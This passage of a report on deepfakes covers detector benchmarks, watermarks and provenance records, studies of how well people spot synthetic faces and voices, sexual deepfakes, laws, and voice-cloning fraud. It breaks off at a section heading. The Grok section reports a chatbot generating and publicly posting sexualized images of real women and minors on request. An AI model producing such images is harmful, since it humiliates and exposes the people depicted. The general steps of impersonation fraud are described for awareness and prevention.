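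The best service, Neural Defend, had an AUC of 0.979 and caught 98.7 percent of the fakes. It also wrongly flagged 3 of the 21 real photographs. If that rate held on a platform with one fake in every thousand items, fewer than 1 percent of the items it flagged would be fake. But with only 21 real photographs, each one changes the false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points, so the true rate could be much lower or higher. Hive, another service, had an AUC of 0.900 and no false alarms, but at the standard threshold it caught only 30 percent of the fakes.

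Accuracy was misleading on this set, because a program that always answered "fake" would be right 79 percent of the time. The chatbot model GLM-5.2 nearly did that, flagging all 21 real photographs as fake, and still had an accuracy of 71 percent. Claude Opus 4.8, the best chatbot model at ranking, flagged no real photographs but caught only 35 percent of the fakes. On Li and colleagues' larger collection, Gemini 3 Pro was right 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 72 percent. Their makers have since released newer models. Li and colleagues attribute the weakness to the chatbots' networks, which learn to recognize objects and scenes and tend to discard the fine detail that detectors use.

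From February to August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested chatbots as voters might use them, and it published the main results that August (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*). Ahmed (2026), a member of the team, describes the work in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. The researchers first gave six chatbots false written claims about elections, and all six declined to endorse them.

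They then asked AI tools for deceptive images, video and audio. Every tool they tested produced something convincing, such as a person stuffing mail ballots into a drop box or a federal memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. When the team asked the chatbots whether these fakes were authentic, most answered wrongly, even about images they had made themselves. Ahmed gives no count of right and wrong answers, so the result is hard to compare with the benchmarks, but it is consistent with them.

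Chatbots also make mistakes about genuine photographs. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave seven of them ten news photographs by photojournalists and asked whether each was real and where and when it was taken. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* reports that the chatbots often answered incorrectly. A user who asks a chatbot about a disputed photograph may therefore become more confident without being better informed.

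A chatbot normally keeps no record of the images it has made for other people, so unless its maker gives it a tool to identify them, it has to rely on appearance to tell whether a picture is its own. The company could solve this by marking every image its generator makes.

### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into its output. In a simple version, a secret key assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel, and the generator adds that amount to the pixel's brightness. Nobody can see a change of one step in 256. Software that has the key multiplies each pixel's deviation from the average by its key value and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture the products mostly cancel. If brightness typically varies by 50 steps, the total for a million pixels will usually lie within about 50 × √1,000,000 = 50,000 of zero. In a marked picture each pixel contributes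 an extra 1, so the total rises by 1,000,000, twenty times the usual variation. Real systems such as Google's SynthID are more elaborate, but they also spread a faint signal over the whole file.

By the same arithmetic, cropping the picture to 100 × 100 pixels reduces the signal to 10,000 and the usual variation to 5,000. The signal is then only twice the variation, so detecting the watermark is much less certain. Strong compression and heavy editing also weaken the signal.

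Under the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) standard, a camera or generator attaches a provenance record to a file, which is a cryptographically signed statement of where the file came from. The signature covers a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If anyone changes the file, the fingerprint no longer matches, unless the editing program adds its own signed entry. Anyone can check the signature and read the record without a secret key. BitMind's contest uses these records to confirm that participants' fakes come from a generator.

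The record is also easy to lose because it is attached to the file and is not part of the picture. A screenshot copies only the picture, and a website that converts an upload to a new format may drop the record. Neither method gives any information about files without a mark. A picture with no record may be a fake from a generator that adds none, an old photograph, or a screenshot. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that both methods depend on voluntary adoption and do not protect against the large amount of unmarked material already in circulation, for which detectors remain the only technical option.

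Visible labels depend on company policy, which can change quickly. In the spring of 2026, Gemini put a visible watermark on images the Brennan Center requested, but by October it no longer did. One version of ChatGPT offered to make a fake Homeland Security memo with a "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" watermark and refused to remove it, while the faster version removed it on request. OpenAI has since fixed this, and in October the faster version drew only a cartoon of the memo.

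Legislators have begun to make marking compulsory. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form, and requires professional users to disclose their deepfakes. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires companies to attach provenance data to the images they generate and to offer the public free detection tools.

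The Brennan Center repeated its recognition test after the California law took effect, and the chatbots still failed to identify AI-made images. The law requires companies to provide a detection tool but doesn't require their chatbots to use it, so the result does not show that companies broke the law. But people who ask a chatbot whether an image is AI-made, as many will, do not yet benefit from the law. The marks are also least likely to appear on fakes from models that people run on their own computers, because users can leave out the marking step.

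## How well people recognize synthetic faces and voices

People who encounter an unmarked fake without a good detector must rely on their eyes and ears. Researchers test how well this works by giving participants a mix of real and synthetic items and asking whether each is real or synthetic. Usually half the items are synthetic, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

### Still faces

Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid published the best-known tests of synthetic faces in 2022, using portraits from StyleGAN2. Their 315 participants each judged 128 faces and were right 48 percent of the time, according to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces*. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *How realistic are AI-generated faces?*, they mistook real faces for synthetic ones as often as the reverse. Another 219 people, who first studied typical flaws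 and then learned after every answer whether it was correct, were right 59 percent of the time.

Another 223 participants rated faces for trustworthiness on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated the synthetic ones 7.7 percent higher on average. That is about a third of a point if the real faces averaged near the middle of the scale. Nightingale and Farid suggested that synthetic faces resemble average faces, which people tend to trust. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and it doesn't show that people would be more willing to give money to someone using a synthetic face.

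In *Is this real?* (2026), Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues repeated the test with 2,203 students, who each rated 100 real and 100 StyleGAN2 faces. The researchers had removed fakes with visible flaws, as a careful forger would, and the students did no better than chance. People have done better in other experiments. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues found that participants beat chance on both faces and voices, but that skill with one did not carry over to the other.

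StyleGAN2 generates faces of people who don't exist, so viewers can't compare them with anyone they remember. Newer image models can also depict a particular person. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* (Kramer, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that viewers made errors even when they knew the face. Accuracy on strangers' faces was already so low that it could hardly fall further, so the main change is that the problem now extends to faces people know.

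### Fifty-six studies together

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. The table gives the average accuracy for each medium with its 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well.

| Medium | Results combined | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
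| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% |
| All | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9–62.1% |

Every interval includes 50 percent, so the data are consistent with guessing but do not establish it, despite the preprint's title, *As good as chance*. Most of the overall interval lies above 50 percent. The audio interval is so wide that listeners could be usually wrong or usually right, so the ranking of the four media is uncertain.

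Diel and colleagues also combined 62 results expressed as odds ratios, which gave a less favorable estimate. The pooled odds ratio was 0.64, which they convert to an accuracy of 0.64 / 1.64 = 39 percent, below chance. Since the two estimates from the same literature differ so much, a single percentage is probably an incomplete summary of it.

### Accuracy and bias

Overall accuracy can hide a habit of answering "real". Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 50 real clips and 50 fakes. Anna is trusting, so she accepts 40 of the real clips but catches only 20 of the fakes. Ben is suspicious, so he accepts only 20 real clips but catches 40 fakes. Both are right 60 times out of 100. At the same rates, on a feed with 10 fakes among 1,000 clips, Anna would make about 204 mistakes and Ben about 596, nearly all of them real clips judged fake.

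Signal detection theory separates skill from habit with two numbers:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

bias = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the share of fakes a person calls fake, F is the share of real items the person calls fake, and z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A sensitivity of zero means that the person can't tell fakes from real items. A positive bias means that the person leans toward answering "real". Anna and Ben both have a sensitivity of 0.59, but her bias is +0.55 and his is −0.55.

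Comparing error rates for real and synthetic media can also expose mistakes in how researchers interpret their results. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 36 silent clips and concluded that viewers tend to assume clips are synthetic. But viewers mistook 36 percent of the real clips for AI and 43 percent of the AI clips for real, so they leaned slightly toward assuming clips were real. The conclusion fit only real nature scenes, about half of which viewers took for AI.

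### Current video generators

In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on videos of everyday scenes, such as people cooking. Each person watched nine real videos and nine made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney, all without sound. Participants were right 62.5 percent of the time, with a sensitivity of 0.66 and almost no bias toward answering "real" or "fake".

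On average, participants estimated their own scores realistically, expecting to get 62 percent right, but they overestimated their rank relative to other people by about 13 percentile points. Individuals varied widely around these averages. Those who were more confident in their verdicts than their results justified were more willing to share the videos and more inclined to call them real. This is a correlation, and participants only stated whether they would share the videos.

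*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested a setting closer to political forgery, in which one person speaks to a camera, an audience or an interviewer. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, judged silent five-second clips. They correctly identified 76.0 percent of the real clips but only 52.6 percent of the fakes from seven recent generators. On two collections of mostly older kinds of fake, such as face swaps and animated portraits, they correctly identified 74.5 and 69.8 percent of the fakes.

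Viewers in the study by Shykula and colleagues had some ability to tell fake clips from real ones. They called 52.6 percent of the fakes fake, more than twice the 24.0 percent of real clips they called fake. Viewers with no such ability would have called both fake about equally often. The paper therefore overstates its result when it calls 52.6 percent near chance and uses the subtitle "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore". The subtitle does fit the clips that one generator, LTX 2.3, made by animating the opening frame of a real video. Viewers called these fake 25.2 percent of the time, about as often as they did real footage. At the other end, they caught 76.5 percent of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0.

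As in *DF26*, detection depended heavily on the generator in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026). Its 20 reviewers identified 68.6 percent of the clips from open-source generators and 52.9 percent of those from closed commercial ones, and every reviewer did worse on the commercial clips. Comparison with real footage doesn't always help. When *SynthForensics* (2026) paired synthetic videos of people with real ones, viewers marked the *SynthForensics* videos as fake only 40.2 percent of the time.

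### Voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 speakers with ElevenLabs, a commercial service, to study two questions, and recruited separate groups of listeners for each.

To test whether a voice clone passes for the person it copies, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told these listeners that some voices might be synthetic. When both clips were real and came from one speaker, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was real and the other was a clone, the median listener answered "same" for 83 percent of pairs. For two different people whose voices a program had picked as similar, the median was 11 percent, so the listeners were not saying "same" to everything.

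A separate group of 300 listeners heard single clips and judged whether each voice was real or synthetic. They knew that some were AI-made and had heard examples. They correctly identified 67.4 percent of the real voices and 60.8 percent of the clones, and did better on longer clips. A clone can therefore pass for a particular person and still sound slightly artificial to a listener who is checking.

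Queen Mary University of London's *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes a 2025 experiment that compared human recordings with voice clones and with generic synthetic voices not modeled on a particular person. According to Live Science, listeners found the clones as believable as the human recordings, but the generic voices less so.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening test, an online game in which 1,768 players made 35,532 judgments covering 138 speech systems. Players caught 71.2 percent of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9 percent in a 2021 version of the game, but they accepted only 64.1 percent of the real recordings as real, down from 72.7 percent. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before but have become more distrustful of real speech.

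Greater suspicion only partly explains the figures. If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have labeled more of both the fake and the real recordings as fake, but these listeners did not. Their sensitivity fell from 1.21 to 0.92, as the table shows, so they had also become worse at telling the two apart. The real recordings in the 2026 game came partly from newer collections, which may account for some of the change.

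| Test | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | Sensitivity | Bias toward "real" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older face fakes (Shykula and colleagues) | 74.5% | 24.5% | 1.35 | 0.02 |
| Recent video generators (Shykula and colleagues) | 52.6% | 24.0% | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Three AI video methods (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| Voice clones (Barrington and colleagues) | 60.8% | 32.6% | 0.73 | 0.09 |
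| Synthetic speech, 2021 (Müller and Choong) | 72.9% | 27.3% | 1.21 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic speech, 2026 (Müller and Choong) | 71.2% | 35.9% | 0.92 | −0.10 |

The sensitivities are approximate because they come from pooled percentages. The 2026 speech figures also average over very different systems. Players caught 75.4 percent of the fakes from older designs like Tacotron 2, 65.9 percent from language models like VALL-E, and 61.3 percent from commercial services, which are the easiest for a fraudster to use.

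### What laboratory tests miss

Unlike most victims of deepfakes, participants in these experiments know that some of the items are fake. Prior information about possible fakes affects how well listeners recognize them, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*. The test of whether clones pass for the same person is therefore probably closer to a fraudulent call than the test in which listeners tried to identify synthetic voices. However, its listeners compared strangers' voices, while a victim may have known the imitated relative's voice for years.

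Few experiments use the kind of speech a scammer would. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), AI voices and human speakers read the same scam scripts, with pauses and filler words such as "um". Listeners were right 37.5 percent of the time and often cited these as signs of a human. The study had only 22 listeners and two human speakers, so it is weak evidence on accuracy, but it shows how easily a forger can imitate the signs people listen for.

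Emotion may also affect detection. In the video part of Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' research, participants in a better mood were worse at spotting deepfakes, according to the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026). Scammers often try to frighten or excite their targets, and no experiment described here reproduces that pressure.

The mix of real and fake items is also unrealistic. Half the clips in the *DF26* test were fake. Participants did not know this, yet most called about half of all the clips real. If people flagged clips as fake at the *DF26* rates on a feed where 1 percent of clips are fake, only about 2 percent of the clips they flagged would be fake.

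Other features of laboratory studies make people seem worse at spotting fakes than they are. Most of the clips are short, many are silent, and they show strangers saying nothing in particular. Someone who gets a call from a cloned voice can consider whether the supposed caller would say such a thing, or hang up and call a number they already have. Calling back works however good the clone is. The experts who labeled Deepfake-Eval-2024 likewise searched for original recordings instead of judging by eye.

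Some evidence suggests that context helps people recognize deepfakes. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) included deepfakes of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un among clips of unknown actors. Detection software rated both videos as almost certainly real, but 70 percent of answers about the Putin video and 56 percent of those about the Kim video were correct. Viewers could consider whether either man would say such things, and whether he would say them in English.

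### Training, feedback and software

Teaching people to recognize fakes brings modest gains. Nightingale and Farid's training and feedback raised accuracy by about 11 points. In a 2023 experiment on English and Mandarin speech, hearing examples of fakes beforehand improved results by less than 4 percent, according to Nautilus. Players of the listening game, who learned the right answer after each round, were 67.0 percent accurate in their first five rounds. Those who had played more than 15 rounds reached 71.0 percent, and players stopped improving after about 20. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up. Across 15 results that involved feedback, software support or exaggerating a fake's flaws, Diel and colleagues found an average accuracy of 65.1 percent (interval 55.2 to 74.5, above chance). But Somoray, Miller and Holmes reviewed such attempts in *Human Performance in Deepfake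 Detection* and found mixed results.

Groh and colleagues tested how consulting software affects people's judgments. In their second experiment, 304 recruited participants rated how likely each video was to be a deepfake. They then saw the estimate of the program that had won the 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 66 to 73 percent. The program alone was right about 80 percent of the 50 videos, so participants would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers. On the full set of 4,000 videos, the program's accuracy was 65 percent.

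Participants' scores improved by 10.4 percent on average when the program was right and fell by 2.7 percent when it was wrong or undecided. These averages leave out the two political deepfakes, about which the program also misled participants. After participants saw the program's estimate, correct answers fell from 70 to 55 percent on the Putin video and from 56 to 34 percent on the Kim video.

Averaging many people's answers helped more reliably. The recruited participants' average verdict was right on 76 percent of the videos, ten percentage points better than a typical individual. The average of the answers they gave after seeing the program's estimates was more accurate than either the program alone or the average of their unaided answers.

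Such combinations work best when people and software make different mistakes, and in recent tests they often do. In Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' research, programs were up to 97 percent accurate on still faces but performed at chance on videos, where people were right about two-thirds of the time. Viewers in the *DF26* test could not tell LTX clips from real footage, but those clips were among the easier ones for several detectors to identify.

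The results for speech are less encouraging. Müller and Choong's detector was 94.5 percent accurate overall, but it may have trained on speech similar to the game's. It did worst on speech from language models, at 83.7 percent, and listeners caught only 65.9 percent of those fakes. Müller and Choong propose that people review the recordings that software is uncertain about.

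## Sexual deepfakes

Sexual deepfakes show people naked or in sexual acts without their consent. Most of the harm to those people happens even when every viewer knows the image is fake, whereas the target of a forged phone call is safe once they recognize the fake.

Abusers usually take ordinary photographs from a person's public profile, use them to obtain a fake sexual image and share it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that the targets are increasingly private people, often in settings such as schools and workplaces. Names and other identifying details often accompany the images, which exposes victims to harassment and stalking as well as humiliation among people they know.

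Some abusers use deepfakes for sexual extortion. They send the fake image to the victim and threaten to publish it unless the victim pays or supplies real nude pictures. The FBI issued a public alert about such schemes in June 2023. Victims may know the image is fake, but they can't control who sees it or what viewers think of it. Researchers have little data on how often people receive threats to share intimate images of any kind, according to *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025).

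Once an image is public, anyone who saved a copy can repost it, and getting even one copy removed can be hard. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, describe an audit of the social network X in which reports of non-consensual sexual content led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints led to fast removals. They also cite interviews with 75 people about the abuse of intimate images, in which the harms included isolation and a rupture in victims' social lives. That research also covers abuse with real photographs, so it is only indirect evidence about deepfakes.

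### Why nobody has to be deceived

Sexual deepfakes have drawn large audiences on websites that openly specialize in them, where viewers can know the videos are fake. In 2019, videos on four such sites had more than 134 million views. By contrast, a scam call fails if the target realizes that the voice is a clone, and a forged speech loses most of its force once viewers know the politician never gave it.

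Most of the defenses in earlier sections therefore do little here. A perfect detector, a watermark or the disclosure that EU law requires would tell those viewers that the images are fake, which they already know. Detection can still help a platform find images to delete, or help a victim convince an employer that a picture is false. The harm is worse when people believe the images are real, but the images are humiliating even when nobody does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, makes the same point about child sexual abuse material, which is harmful even when everyone can see that it is synthetic.

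### The 96 percent figure

The most repeated statistic about deepfakes is that 96 percent of deepfake videos are pornographic. It comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), a report by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed detection technology. In June and July 2019, Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online. Of these, 13,254 were on sites devoted to deepfake pornography and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, which together make 96 percent. The other 622 were on YouTube and three other general video sites.

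Ajder and colleagues counted pornographic and non-pornographic deepfakes differently. They used software to list every video on the largest dedicated pornography sites. On YouTube, a search for "deepfake" returned too many videos about deepfakes, so the team counted only videos from channels that mostly published them. This method would have missed a political fake from an ordinary account, or any fake left unlabeled because its maker wanted people to believe it. The team also used only English-language sources and left out still images, sound recordings and private messages. If it found one in ten of the non-pornographic videos, pornography's true share was 14,056 / (14,056 + 6,220), or 69 percent. Pornography probably did make up most deepfake video in 2019, but the exact figure depends heavily on where the team looked.

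The count also overrepresents well-known victims. All of the people identified on the pornography sites were women, and 99 percent worked in entertainment. But the team identified them by looking up names from video titles in Wikidata, a public database that covers well-known people well but would rarely include a student or an office worker.

The 96% figure cannot describe deepfakes today because it predates cheap voice cloning, AI campaign ads and video generators that anyone can instruct in plain language. Yet the summary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states it in the present tense: "Studies show that 96% of deepfake videos online are pornographic." The only source for this claim is the Deeptrace count. The security organization ASIS International then repeated the figure in its account of the report.

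### Surveys of adults and teenagers

The safety report also gives a figure of 15 percent for UK adults who have seen deepfake pornography, but the correct figure is 18.8 percent. Its source, *Behind the Deepfake* (Sippy, Enock and colleagues, 2024), surveyed 1,403 adults online in mid-2024, using a sample that matched the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. The 15 percent is an average across three kinds of harmful deepfake, with 18.8 percent for pornography, 9.0 percent for fraud and 15.8 percent for other harmful fakes, such as health misinformation.

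Both figures are counts of viewers, not victims, and rely on respondents' memory. On average, 3.5 percent of the same respondents said they had seen political deepfakes that the researchers had invented for the survey. Of the respondents, 49.3 percent said they had seen deepfakes made for entertainment or education. That doesn't measure how many of each kind exist, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly all deepfake videos are pornographic.

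Survey estimates of how many people have been victims vary widely. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited in the safety report, 2.2 percent (about 350 people) said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. Sippy and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 6,109 people aged 16 to 64 in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, in which 11.3 percent said that someone had created such images of them and 10.1 percent said that someone had threatened to distribute them.

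Much of the gap probably comes from wording, since the 2019 survey's questions covered "digitally altered" images as well as deepfakes and so included ordinary photo editing. Men reported more abuse than women in that survey, although the images researchers find online overwhelmingly show women. Neither survey could count people who never learned an image of them existed.

The evidence on teenagers is thinner. A 2023 survey by Internet Matters, a British online-safety organization, found that 10 percent of children aged 13 to 16 had experienced fake nude images or knew someone who had, according to DIGIT.FYI. The share of victims must be much smaller, since many children can know the same victim. The Christian Institute's *One in six UK adults report seeing deepfake porn* describes a poll for *The Guardian* of 4,300 secondary school teachers in England. About one in ten knew of pupils making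 sexual deepfake videos in the previous school year. Several teachers may have been describing the same incident, so the poll does not measure how many pupils were involved. Both results suggest that the problem has reached many schools.

### Abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material online. In 2025 it identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse, 14 percent more than in 2024, according to its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440, and they often showed real, recognizable children, according to the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’*. Analysts placed 65 percent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos.

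These totals depend on where analysts looked and how much time they had. If the two sets of figures cover the same kind of material, still images fell from about 7,000 in 2024 to 4,589 in 2025. Offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have spent more time on it. The jump in videos is so large that a change in searching alone probably doesn't explain it.

### The Grok episode

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its chatbot Grok an image-editing feature on X. Users began asking it, in public replies, for sexualized versions of other people's photographs. Grok replied in the same thread, so a single request both produced and published an image. Fatimah (2026) reports in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that by 3 January 2026 Grok's account had posted an admission of "lapses in safeguards".

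Several groups then tried to measure Grok's output of sexualized images. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covered more than 20,000 images. The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that Grok had made 1.8 million sexualized images of women. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, based on a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok made in the period. Fontana and colleagues studied public conversations some weeks later, after X had imposed restrictions.

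| Count | Period in 2025–26 | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Published 5 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| The New York Times | Nine days around New Year | Sexualized images of women | 41% of posts |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 9 January | Sexualized images of men, women or children | 65% of images |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Sexual images of real people without consent | About 3% of image conversations |

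With a sample of 20,000, the sampling error in the 3 million estimate is only about 30,000 either way. The definition matters far more, because the Center classified images by whether they were sexualized and whether they appeared to show a child, which doesn't establish whether the people shown were real or had consented. An AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), nevertheless describes all 3 million as non-consensual. The estimate of 23,000 images of children is much less precise because it is based on about 100 images in the sample, though even the low end of its range is very large.

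X restricted the feature on 14 January. The block applied only where such images are illegal, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. The fall from 65 to 3 percent in the table can't be used to measure the block's effect, because Fontana and colleagues used a much narrower definition, counting a conversation only if a user had explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok had complied. They still found about 1,500 such conversations among 50,041, spread over the whole five weeks. About 81 percent of the targets appeared to be women, and 23 percent were private individuals.

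In June 2026 Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

SpaceDaily's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) reported that several countries banned Grok in January. Ofcom (2026), Britain's online safety regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January and kept it open after X announced its restrictions. Ofcom can fine X up to 10 percent of its global revenue. The European Commission began its own investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) reported in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that the Commission's case was still open in early December. She found that X's three annual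 risk reports never assessed Grok, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material a low risk.

The episode has also led to lawsuits in the United States. On 23 November two state attorneys general sued Musk's companies, arguing that the companies had avoided safeguards when designing Grok (AsiaOne, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). Victims have sued too, and some allege that Grok made naked images from photographs of them as children (Hutchinson, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*, 2026).

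### What the laws do, and the first evidence of effect

By 2023, 48 American states had laws against intimate-image abuse, but Congress had repeatedly failed to pass a federal one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, in force since 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-generated. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images when notified, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this requirement.

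Britain's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess and reduce their users' exposure to content that is already criminal, and Ofcom enforces those duties. In February 2025 the government proposed an offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI generator for child abuse images (Internet Watch Foundation, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). The EU went further with a ban on "nudification" tools, which took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle doubts that new prohibitions will achieve much while regulators don't vigorously enforce existing rules.

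Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro provide the best early evidence on the US Take It Down Act. The House of Representatives passed the Act on 28 April 2025, and a week later one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes closed after a service provider cut it off. The researchers tracked three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened on each forum without these two events, they combined other categories of pornography into a mix that had followed a similar trend to the deepfake section before the vote. Deepfake activity stayed at or above the estimate on all three forums. Requests for new images also rose, and the researchers found no sign that the forums were removing anything.

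They conclude that activity moved elsewhere and did not shrink. The move is better supported than the lack of decline, because forums that absorb some of a closed site's users will grow even if many others give up. On one forum the growth started before the vote, so something else must have contributed. The data also end more than seven months before the removal duty began, so they can test the effects of the threat of prosecution and the loss of one site, but not of the takedown system. Repeating the audit of X, in which three weeks of reports had achieved nothing, would test that system more directly.

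### Why security assessments paid more attention to politics

Deeptrace's report has three pages on deepfake pornography and six on politics and cybersecurity, although pornography made up 96 percent of the deepfake videos it counted. Experts found no sign of manipulation in the videos from its two main political cases, in Gabon and Malaysia.

Threat assessments probably give sexual deepfakes less attention partly because of who commissions and writes them. Governments, banks and security companies want to know about threats to elections, money and institutions. Bateman's 2020 paper, for example, covered the financial system by design. A company that sells detection technology also has more to offer a bank that fears deception than a woman depicted in a video that viewers already know is fake. The person responsible may be a classmate or a former partner, who isn't on the usual list of hostile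 actors, and many victims are reluctant to report the abuse.

Another likely reason is that the harm looked familiar. People made sexual composites in darkrooms and later in Photoshop, so an analyst looking for new dangers could see deepfakes as nothing new. But the older methods took skill and labor, which gave private people some protection. A grounded assessment compares a new tool with simpler alternatives, so it should have counted the loss of that protection as a major change.

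## Fraud with cloned voices and faces

A fraudster has to fool the target only until the money leaves the account, and criminals were doing this long before deepfakes. The usual corporate version is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive, colleague or supplier and asks for a transfer. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists $3.0 billion in losses from this fraud in 2025, as reported by victims to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Following one of these frauds from the payer's side shows where a cloned voice or a swapped face helps the criminal.

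### Four steps to a transfer

1. A trusted identity. A message or call comes from someone the target has reason to obey or help, such as a finance director, a supplier or a grandson.
2. An urgent request. The caller needs money moved today and often wants it kept quiet, which discourages the target from asking colleagues.
3. A channel with no check. The target answers in the same email thread, chat or call, so every reply comes from the criminal.
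4. A transfer. The money reaches an account the criminal controls and quickly moves on.

Impersonation scams don't require AI. For Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of American adults with follow-up interviews, one woman described how her father lost money while issuing his company's payroll. He received an email, apparently from an employee, requesting a change to the employee's direct-deposit details. He was busy and made the change immediately. Another woman sent $60 to a scammer who had taken over the social media account of a friend who sometimes ran short of money.

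A synthetic voice or face mainly helps a criminal impersonate someone the target trusts. It also weakens a common safeguard. Many employees have learned to distrust emails and ask to speak to the person, but a convincing fake call makes them believe they have done that check. The urgency, the secrecy and the bank transfer work as they do in older versions of the fraud.

Cloning is useful to a scammer only if the target would recognize the voice. In Gallup's survey, scammers most often posed as technical support staff (19 percent of scams), bank or credit union employees (15 percent), people in government, politics or law enforcement (14 percent) and financial advisors (13 percent). Few victims know what their bank's fraud department sounds like, so any fluent speaker can pose as an employee there. Cloning matters more when the scammer poses as a boss or a relative.

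### The British energy firm, 2019

The first famous case of voice-cloning fraud may not have involved a cloned voice. In March 2019, the chief executive of a British energy firm took a call from a man he believed was his boss, the head of the German parent company. The caller asked him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and the executive sent it. The Wall Street Journal reported the case that August, citing the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name the firm.

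The executive said he had recognized his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The criminals called again to say that the parent company had reimbursed the money, and a third time to ask for another payment. By then the executive had noticed that no reimbursement had arrived and that the call came from an Austrian number, so he refused, even though the voice had not changed.

The insurer attributed the voice to commercial software, but the published account includes no recording or forensic test, and a skilled mimic could also have produced a German accent over the phone. The technology of the time gives some reason for doubt, since the clones that Jia and colleagues made in 2018 only roughly resembled their targets and text-to-speech was poorly suited to live conversation. But the criminals might have found plenty of recordings of a senior executive to train on, and the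 phone line would have hidden many flaws. The case shows that criminals can obtain a large payment with a convincing voice, but it remains unproved that a machine made this one.

### Arup, 2024

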